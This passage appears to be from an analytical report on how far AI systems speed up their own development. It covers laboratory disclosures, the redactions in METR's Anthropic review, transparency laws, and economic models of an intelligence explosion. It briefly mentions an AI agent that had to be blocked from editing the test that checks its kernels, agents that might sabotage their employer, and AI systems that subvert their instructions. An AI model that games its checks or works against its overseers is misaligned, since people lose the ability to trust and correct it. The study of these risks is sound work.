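Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, treats automated AI research as a risk. The framework sets critical levels for machine-learning research, at which a model's research abilities could make it harder for society to manage the risks of AI unless the company takes precautions. If a model reaches one of these levels, Google must prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before releasing the model widely.

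Google may use evidence of how much its own research has sped up, as well as test results, to judge whether a model is close to such a level. Its reason is that it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does. Outsiders would learn more from this internal evidence than from a test score, because it concerns real research at a frontier laboratory.

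Google included machine-learning research in its risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Such an assessment measures how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, not how much it has contributed to its successor. A model well below that level could still find a faster kernel, and one that does well on research tests may contribute little if nobody uses it for research.

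### Meta and xAI

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that writes kernels for the different kinds of chip in the company's data centres. The agent made kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours.

In one case, the agent merged a matrix multiplication with a normalisation step (which keeps numbers within a stable range), so the chip moved less data. *KernelEvolve* notes that an expert might have had the same idea, but finding the right tile sizes would then have taken extensive trial and error, which the agent did automatically. The agent's kernels match expert work, so the main benefit is saving Meta's engineers time.

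These speedups were measured, but only for single kernels. If a kernel accounts for 5% of training time, making it twice as fast saves 2.5% of the total.

Engineers can also speed up kernels without a language model. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD chips, describes a tool called Origami that chooses tile sizes. Engineers previously tested many sizes and stored the best ones in a table. This became impractical for recommendation models, which choose what to show users, because a single model can involve thousands of matrix shapes. Origami instead uses the chip's properties to calculate how long each option should take, and chooses one in microseconds.

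*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trained DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, used a solver to find tile sizes that fit within the chip's limits. This reduced the running time of a common matrix-multiplication kernel by 6.55%. The project also built an agent that writes kernels, and prevented it from editing the test that checks their accuracy.

Origami and the solver do much the same job as the rule that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini. Without AlphaEvolve, Google might have used a method like these and saved part of the same 1%. Because the chips and starting points differ, the published percentages don't show which method is best.

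Elon Musk's company xAI has published less on this question. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses three dangerous uses of the model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It does not assess automated AI research. This omission doesn't show whether xAI uses agents to improve its models, because the card is a safety document and xAI would have little reason to explain there how it chose Grok's training settings.

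### MiniMax and "self-evolution"

The Chinese company MiniMax made one of the boldest public claims when it released M2.7 on 18 March 2026, describing it as the company's first model to take a deep part in its own evolution. MiniMax supports the claim with an account of daily research work, an experiment on agent software and a set of machine-learning competitions.

MiniMax's description of daily work is the most closely related to training. A researcher on the reinforcement-learning team discusses an idea with an agent, which looks up earlier work, prepares the data and starts the experiment. The agent then monitors the run, reads the logs, fixes errors and analyses the results, while people make the critical decisions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 can handle 30–50% of this workflow.

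CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) describes the model as taking on 30–50% of the workload in certain research settings. MiniMax doesn't explain whether it counted tasks, hours or steps, and it doesn't report how much better or cheaper M2.7's training became as a result.

MiniMax reported a 30% rise in performance on its internal tests from an experiment on agent software. M2.7 worked alone for more than 100 rounds to improve how well a model wrote programs. In each round, it studied failed attempts, changed the software around the model, ran the tests again and decided whether to keep the change.

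None of the changes MiniMax lists involved training. M2.7 wrote more specific working instructions and added a check that detects when an agent is stuck in a loop. It also searched for better sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. These settings apply when a finished model writes text, and a numerical search could have tuned them too. MiniMax doesn't report how much of the 30% came from each change.

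The size of the gain is also unclear, because MiniMax doesn't say whether the 30% improvement is relative or in percentage points. Starting from 40%, for example, a relative improvement would be a rise to 52%, and one in percentage points would be a rise to 70%. MiniMax also doesn't say whether it held back any tests that M2.7 had not used to choose its changes. Google did hold back tests for its kernel, which makes its 23% figure more reliable.

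M2.7 did train small models in the competitions. MiniMax entered it in 22 machine-learning competitions from an OpenAI benchmark, each of which can run on a single GPU. Over three 24-hour attempts, M2.7 won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for GPT-5.4. This shows that M2.7 could carry out a complete machine-learning project on a small scale, but not that it improved its own training.

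### Open weights and open recipes

Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI and DeepSeek, publish much more about how they train their models than Google does about Gemini. Outsiders can compare each setting of DeepSeek's V4-Flash with that of its successor. DeepSeek and StepFun have also published the formulas they fitted for choosing such settings.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is meant to provide essential information about the model, such as its known limitations and safety performance. Google DeepMind says the card contains more than earlier ones did, and hopes the additional information about the training data will help other developers. But the card is a short overview and can't replace the detailed settings needed to repeat the training.

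Developers can release a model's weights (its trained parameters) without publishing the details of how they trained it. Anyone can download and run M2.7, but MiniMax's announcement doesn't give the learning rate, data mixture or number of training tokens. Four other Chinese developers, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi, have also released weights. Outsiders can test these models and train them further, but they can't tell from the weights how the developer chose the training settings.

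Even a complete training recipe doesn't show whether AI helped develop it. A reader can't tell from DeepSeek's learning rate of 0.0002 whether an engineer or an AI agent chose it, or whether it was calculated from a fitted scaling law. A developer that publishes nothing about agents may use them every day or not at all. To show what AI contributed, a developer would have to publish both the recipe and a record of the changes it tried, including who or what proposed each one, how much it helped, and whether it became part of the final training run.

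## Why do laboratories disclose so little?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing company-wide indicators, such as how much their researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. They still keep private their frontier training recipes, the methods they use to search for better ones, and the gain from each change.

### How recipes became secret

OpenAI used to publish details of how it trained its models. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives the model's size (175 billion parameters), its learning rate (0.00006), its batch size (3.2 million tokens) and the share of each source in the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large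 models as its reasons.

The GPT-4 report did say that OpenAI had accurately predicted the final model's loss from small runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It didn't say which settings OpenAI had tested or chosen.

Other companies also disclose little about training. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, though part of the fall may be due to new criteria and newly added companies. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so a company can sell language models and still be very open about them, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable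 one.

### Reasons the companies have stated

The reason companies give most consistently is commercial. A good training recipe takes a lot of compute to find but almost none to copy. Hugging Face spent more than a third of SmolLM3's GPU-hours on experiments, debugging and a restart, most of which a competitor with the recipe could have skipped.

OpenAI also wants legal protection for what it keeps private. Its proposal for a US federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), would let companies remove trade secrets from their public safety reports. US law treats information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes its data mixture permanently loses this protection. Failed trials can also be trade secrets, because knowing about them would save a competitor from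 repeating them. The logs of an automated search consist mostly of failures (Karpathy's agent rejected about 680 of its 700 changes), so a company has a reason to keep the failures private too.

Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential data that could speed up other AI developers.

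Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy on scaling, defended the redactions on the day METR's report came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that it would be wrong to reveal exactly what drives the speed-up, because the information is commercially sensitive and publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He argued that this would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic was still assessing this trade-off, but he thought it had made the right call.

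His second argument only works if the speed-up is real and other companies could reproduce it. If AI had contributed little, there would be no roadmap to hide. The redactions are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic takes its own acceleration seriously, since a company would also hide ordinary improvements for commercial reasons. METR also knew the unreleased models only by substitute codenames such as "Model 2", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

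### Reasons that outsiders infer

The laboratories may also be unable to give an exact answer. To measure what one change gained, a developer would have to train the final model again without it. Measuring 20 changes would take 20 more full training runs, and the separate gains would not add up to the total if some changes only work together. Developers instead test changes on small models, so they can only estimate the gain at full size. There is also no obvious way to divide the credit when a researcher discusses an idea with Codex and Codex suggests the modification that makes it work.

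McCandlish's post supports this explanation. He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to determine by how much. But missing records can't be the whole explanation. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes past figures on algorithmic efficiency and information linking progress to particular staff members. Anthropic therefore has at least some of the evidence an estimate would need, and chose not to publish it.

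Investors may be another reason. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic was planning to go public in November, in what could be the largest share offering ever. A company that sells shares can be sued over misleading statements, so its lawyers have reason to prefer a few well-supported figures to many uncertain ones. Investors are also paying partly for the unpublished recipes. Both points are inferences from Anthropic's position, not reasons that McCandlish gave.

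A precise figure could also have regulatory consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety policies with thresholds for AI-driven research, and publishing an exact speed-up would make it easier for others to argue that a company had crossed one. Partial disclosure can lead to demands for the rest. After METR's report appeared, Mowshowitz suggested that members of Congress should want to see the full version and should subpoena Anthropic. A cautious company could conclude that publishing nothing would have been safer.

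### Testing the reasons

Companies do talk about AI's role in training when it makes their products look good. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the company credits early versions of the model with helping its team to "improve training and support the deployment of later versions". MiniMax made a similar claim about M2.7. Such statements advertise a model without revealing anything that competitors could copy or critics could check. They also bias the public evidence toward successes, because a company has little reason to announce that its agents made a long search and found nothing.

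Google's disclosure about AlphaEvolve shows that laboratories can give more detail. Google explained how the search worked and reported its effect on Gemini's training time. It probably lost little competitive advantage by doing so, because a rule for choosing tile sizes on Google's own chips is of limited use to anyone else. Disclosing a better data mixture would help every competitor, but a company could still publish the size of the gain and leave out the mixture.

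The strongest evidence against secrecy comes from cases where outsiders checked a company's claims. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was the report's use of a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* adds that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Ordinary readers had only Anthropic's summary of this evidence.

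METR also examined the risk report that Anthropic published in August, along with a private version and other internal data. According to ETV Bharat, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Someone who relied on the public version would therefore have underestimated the acceleration the report was meant to assess.

METR does not object to every redaction. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of rogue AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains why November was different. An assessment of whether an agent might sabotage its employer can leave out most training methods,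 but those methods are much of the evidence about why models are improving faster.

Anthropic still has a serious argument for withholding details. A company can't take information back once it has published it, and knowing which ideas worked is often most of their value. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred promising directions and enough compute to test ten. If a rival said that most of its gain came from agents building reinforcement-learning exercises, the laboratory would know where to start, even if the rival disclosed no settings. The public would get a better-supported estimate, but a government would probably respond in much the same way to a speed-up of 1.7 as to one of 1.9. If faster progress is dangerous, the disclosure would therefore do more harm than good.

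The opposing argument is that companies shouldn't decide alone what to disclose. If AI is speeding up its own development, the consequences reach far beyond the companies, which have a large financial interest in how others judge the evidence. Anthropic's safety and commercial reasons both favor withholding information, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could also intensify competition between developers. A company that doesn't know how far ahead its rivals are may overestimate their lead and rush.

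I think both arguments are right, but they apply to different information. Details of methods mainly help competitors, while the overall pace of progress mainly helps the public judge the risk. A company could publish the pace and keep the methods private. Anthropic partly did this by letting METR publish its main estimate. But ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, so they covered some information about pace. Anthropic may have redacted this because the scores of unreleased models would show competitors how strong its next release was likely to be.

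### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI cover the risks of models and contain little about how developers found their training recipes. The EU has the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. In the United States, the main laws are state laws.

| Law or code | What developers provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
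| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on training methods, key design choices, data and compute | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | The public |
| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework and a risk report for each of the most capable models | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The public |
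| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | The state's emergency services office |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of the training recipe. Developers must document their main design choices and the reasons for them, so European officials, who must keep trade secrets confidential, could learn a good deal that the public can't. But like any published recipe, the documentation doesn't show whether a person or a program proposed each setting. For example, a developer could explain its learning rate by writing that this value gave the lowest loss in small runs.

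The Code of Practice names automated AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess risk. Because this item concerns what a model might be able to do, a developer can address it fully without reporting what the model actually contributed to its successor.

SB 53 is relevant mainly because of its rule on internal use, which includes letting agents run a laboratory's experiments. The assessments under this rule cover catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company could judge that risk to be low and never mention that its agents had improved the data mixture. SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets from their public documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An inspector could ask for the original later, but this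 doesn't help outside researchers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company applies these rules. OpenAI wrote it to meet the baseline requirements of several laws, including SB 53, and it also serves as the public summary that the EU code calls for. Its main risk categories are cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It explains how OpenAI manages those risks but not how OpenAI chooses its training settings.

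New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also covers frontier developers, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says the three state laws share common requirements. OpenAI supports all three but still asks for a separate duty to report on AI-driven research, which suggests that none of them includes one.

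There is no equivalent federal law. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed reporting requirements for companies that develop advanced models or run large computing clusters. METR's *Updates* include its response. Two years later, OpenAI was still asking Congress for national rules.

### Proposals for mandatory reporting

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to measure their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of future AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes that companies describe in public reports how they track this progress, with trade secrets removed, and share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements and report their findings to it. CAISI could recommend safeguards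 but could not block a release.

In September, OpenAI went further and wrote that companies should have to track their progress publicly. In November it repeated this and asked for a duty to report the indicators themselves. It published figures in both months without waiting for a law. Lehane (2026) makes the company's wider case for national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants governments to develop common ways of measuring self-improvement and would apply the safety rules only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models.

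The proposal also suits OpenAI. A company that reports alone gives information to its competitors and gets none back, whereas a law would make them all report. Under the proposal, Congress would also override state laws on frontier safety, leaving OpenAI with one set of rules to follow. These benefits to OpenAI don't make mandatory reporting a bad idea, but they are a reason for lawmakers to look closely at the exceptions. A right to remove "proprietary information" could let companies withhold nearly everything that outsiders would need to estimate how much recipe search contributes.

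A law would also have to come after reliable measurements, which don't yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for presenting a sequence of duties as a list and not stating their prerequisites. OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards self-improvement and that CAISI needs more staff, money and authority. OpenAI's two reports are hard to compare because they measure agents' running time and success rates differently. Reports from five companies, each with its own definitions, would be even harder to compare.

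Researchers have started to work out what companies should count. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing tests don't show how much automation happens in practice or what follows from it. They propose a set of metrics that compensate for each other's weaknesses, and sort them by who could collect them:

- Companies could fairly easily track the number of researchers, how they divide their compute between uses, and what share of research spending goes on capital. Tracking how researchers spend their time would take somewhat more work.
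- Governments could set up confidential reporting on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions, compute use and the capital share, and possibly publish only totals for the whole industry.
- Independent groups could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software.

The capital share shows why such indicators are useful but limited. If a laboratory spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff, its capital share is 75%. If agents let it double its spending on research computing without hiring anyone, the share rises to 86%. A rising share could therefore indicate that AI is replacing human work. But the share would rise just as much if the laboratory spent the extra money on larger experiments designed by people, so Chan and colleagues want several metrics read together.

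Confidential reporting addresses much of McCandlish's objection, because a total for the whole industry gives no company a roadmap. But with so few frontier laboratories, a total is not very anonymous. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the combined figure of the other two.

These indicators would show how much research is becoming automated, but they would not show separately how much recipe search contributes. A developer could measure that contribution in small test runs and report it without revealing any settings. It would first need a rule for dividing the credit when people and software had worked on the same change.

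## What does AI's share of an improvement mean?

To divide the credit for an improvement, you have to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. Let g be the rate at which a laboratory's models improve, for example in ECI points a year. Let g0 be the rate they would have reached in the same period without AI assistance. Then

counterfactual share = (g − g0) / g

Nobody can observe g0. The lab's earlier rate of progress is a poor substitute, because the lab has since hired people, bought processors and probably used up its easiest ideas.

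### One laboratory, four percentages

A hypothetical laboratory's models gained 10 points a year before it adopted agents and now gain 15. The laboratory has also bought more computing power for experiments, which would have raised the rate to 12 without agents. Its agents write 80% of its code and complete 40% of its research tasks.

| AI's share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The improvement (counterfactual share) | (15 − 12) / 15 | 20% |
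| The acceleration | (15 − 12) / (15 − 10) | 60% |
| The code | Count of lines | 80% |
| The tasks | Count of tasks | 40% |

All four percentages are correct. The shares of code and tasks measure work, and they would be just as high if the work had produced no improvement. The share of the acceleration excludes the 10 points a year that the laboratory was already gaining, so it is three times the counterfactual share. These last two shares are easy to confuse in news reports. The Indian Express reports METR's conclusion that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but this doesn't imply that AI caused most of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

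AI's share of an acceleration can exceed 100%. If ideas had become so hard to find that, without agents, the invented laboratory would have slowed to 8 points a year, AI would account for 47% of the improvement and 140% of the acceleration.

The result also depends on what "without AI" means. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. A team that suddenly lost its agents would have no time to replace them, whereas a laboratory that had never had agents would have hired more engineers and written better conventional tools. Its g0 would therefore be higher and AI's share lower.

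In recipe search, the realistic alternative to an agent is usually another kind of search. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and the classical method TPE got practically the same score. The agent therefore gets credit for the whole gain if the alternative is no search, but for almost none of it if the alternative is TPE.

### Growth accounting

Economists explain a country's growth by adding up the growth of its inputs, such as labour and machines, and attributing the remainder to better methods. The same accounting works for AI models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Multiplying it by the training compute gives effective compute, and on a logarithmic scale the growth rates add up:

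growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that training compute quadruples in a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, which is close to the long-run estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Effective compute then grows twelvefold. In natural logarithms, that is 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.48 (after rounding), so better algorithms account for 44% of the growth. If efficiency would only have doubled without AI, effective compute would have grown eightfold, and AI's counterfactual share is

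(ln 12 − ln 8) / ln 12 = 16%

AI's share of the algorithmic progress alone is 37%. Logarithms are needed because shares calculated directly from the factors change with the length of the period. The factors 12 and 8 give a share of 33% for one year, but 56% for two years at the same rates. The logarithmic share is 16% for both periods.

AI can also contribute to growth in training compute. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule frees some of Google's computing power for training. The faster kernel AlphaEvolve found lets the same chips do more training in a day, which counts as more compute if you measure compute in operations and as better efficiency if you measure it in chip-hours. Better models also bring in revenue, and laboratories spend part of it on processors. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in one of their models, but few people would call it AI helping with research.

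Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure directly, so researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. If a laboratory used more compute than outsiders think, they will count the gains from the extra compute as algorithmic progress, and anyone estimating AI's contribution may credit those gains to AI.

### When the shares add up to 140%

The invented laboratory made two changes, so there are four cases to compare. The table gives the rate of progress for each, in points a year.

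| | Old experiment compute | New experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 10 | 12 |
| With agents | 11 | 15 |

The rate rose by 5 points. Removing the agents would eliminate 3 of those points, or 60% of the gain, and removing the new compute would eliminate 4, or 80%. The shares add up to 140% because agents are more useful when they have processors to test their ideas on. This joint benefit is 2 points, and both shares include it because removing either the agents or the compute would eliminate it.

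A Shapley division, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. It averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. The agents add 1 point if they come first and 3 if they come after the compute, for an average of 2. The compute adds 2 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes after the agents, for an average of 3. The agents therefore get 40% of the credit and the compute gets 60%.

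Counterfactual shares can also add up to less than 100%. AlphaEvolve and Google's ordinary chip-design software found the same improvement to a TPU circuit. Either tool alone would have been enough to get the improvement into the finished chip, so each has a share of zero. A Shapley division gives each tool half the credit.

The method needs a result for every combination of changes, which means 1,024 results for ten changes, but a laboratory observes only the combination it used. The result also depends on how you list the changes, since counting new processors and new networking equipment separately rather than together can alter the agents' share. A laboratory deciding whether to keep its agents needs to know that it would lose 3 points a year without them, not how to divide the improvement fairly.

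### Can more labour replace experiments?

How much agents contribute depends on whether a laboratory can make up for a shortage of experiment compute with more thinking. Economists describe this with a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is research labour (by people or AI), K is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

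Set a to 0.5, start with L and K both equal to 1, and suppose that agents multiply research labour by ten while compute stays the same. With ρ = −1,

Y = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.8

This is Amdahl's law again, for a project in which half the work is done ten times as fast. The table shows the results for other values of ρ, along with the most that unlimited labour could achieve.

| ρ | σ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
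|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 5.5 | no limit |
| close to 0 | 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| −0.4 | about 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| minus infinity (perfect complements) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With perfect complements, ten times the labour doesn't increase output, because every idea needs an experiment and the number of experiments hasn't changed. If compute also rises tenfold, output rises tenfold for every value of ρ.

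The same formula can describe a single researcher's day. METR (2026) uses it to examine how Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code affects research, with coding and all other work as the two inputs. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates the gain in the researcher's output at about 2.8 times, almost regardless of σ. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so they must be coding more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much. The extra speed roughly offsets the smaller value of each additional line.

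### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for frontier laboratories. They used 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method assumes that when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down buys more compute per employee. The more strongly it responds, the easier it must be to replace employees with compute.

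Their baseline calculation gave σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. Because larger models need larger experiments, they then measured compute by the number of experiments near the size of the company's frontier models, instead of by total computing power. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. With equal weights and compute fixed, ten times the labour would raise output about 4.6 times under the baseline estimate and not at all if σ is zero.

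The results differ because the two versions measure different prices. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as you would expect if compute can easily replace people. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

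Neither version is clearly right. The baseline has somewhat better data, but if total compute were the right measure, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The frontier version has a more serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier experiments for the whole period, although the calculation is supposed to measure how companies vary that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

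Later work has not settled the question. The 2026 paper Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate exists and that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. In US manufacturing, for example, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7 (the ρ = −0.4 row in the table), but manufacturing is weak evidence about AI laboratories. A constant σ is also a strong assumption. With ρ = −1, a hundred times more compute wouldn't quite double the output of the same staff, and laboratories that spend billions on processors presumably expect more than that.

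Some researchers assume that ρ is close to 0, which turns the formula into L^a × K^(1 − a). If companies minimise their costs, a should equal labour's share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, based on US research and development in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. Ten times the labour would multiply output by 5 with the higher value and by about 2.2 with the lower value. The lower value is more relevant here because it comes from AI developers.

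Experiments would provide better evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Ideas get harder to find

More research output doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find. Whitfill and Wu describe this with

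growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × Y^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Y is research output from the CES formula and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, the same amount of research produces slower growth as methods improve. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, as agents do when they all try the same kinds of change.

When progress is steady, the two effects combine into one number, the return to research:

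r = λ / (1 − φ) = growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research output

For efficiency to keep tripling every year, research output has to triple every year if r = 1 and grow ninefold if r = 0.5. A laboratory's progress will slow down if its research output stops growing, so AI may be contributing a lot even when the rate of progress is constant.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

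Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if staff and training compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires each gain in capability to lead, through better research, to a further gain that is at least as large. They follow a gain of one ECI point around the loop:

1. The better model raises research effort by some percentage x. This is the link with the least evidence.
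2. More research effort improves algorithmic efficiency. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r = 1.
3. Better efficiency raises capability. In Epoch AI's data, 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 ECI points.

The further gain is therefore 0.065 × x points. For it to reach one point, each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

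To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers almost no benefit at the earlier date. For the later date, they use the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Each point gained would lead to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3 points including the first. Feedback of this strength more than doubles the effect of other improvements, but it fades without new ones.

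The true figure is probably lower than 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, partly because labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so 9% would be high enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents are now a large part of research spending, research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule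 out a substantial acceleration.

Others expect much stronger feedback once AI can do all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the feedback would probably outpace diminishing returns even with fixed computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how fast this could happen. In its model, better software also means more AI research labour. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

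Cunningham and colleagues measure the partial automation of 2025 and 2026, so this doesn't directly contradict them. The disagreement is about bottlenecks. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that accounting for experiment compute cuts the return to AI labour by about a factor of three, to below 1. A cut that large would stop the acceleration unless the return had been above 3. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and compute are complements, growth explodes only if ideas become easier to find as methods improve, a stricter condition that they consider fairly implausible.

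The time it takes to train a model is another obstacle. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that earlier work neglected how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. In the 17-month scenario, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but the main training run for Olmo 3 took 56 days. Some improvements, such as faster inference code, don't require training a new model, but most changes to a training recipe do.

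The kind of improvement matters too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that make AI research labour cheaper from gains that let AI do tasks only people could do before. It assumes research tasks are complements. If people still have to choose which experiments to run, each further halving of the cost of coding agents helps less, while an agent that can choose experiments removes the bottleneck.

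Recipe search may run into such limits early. Agents tend to take the easy gains first, as Cunningham and Shetty argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). Some parts of training also have a ceiling. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel running at 50% of the chip's full efficiency can become at most twice as fast, however good the agent is. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, and less with network architectures, where checking an idea takes a lot of them. The result could be a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts AI can improve no longer limit progress.

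## What can benchmark and compute trends reveal?

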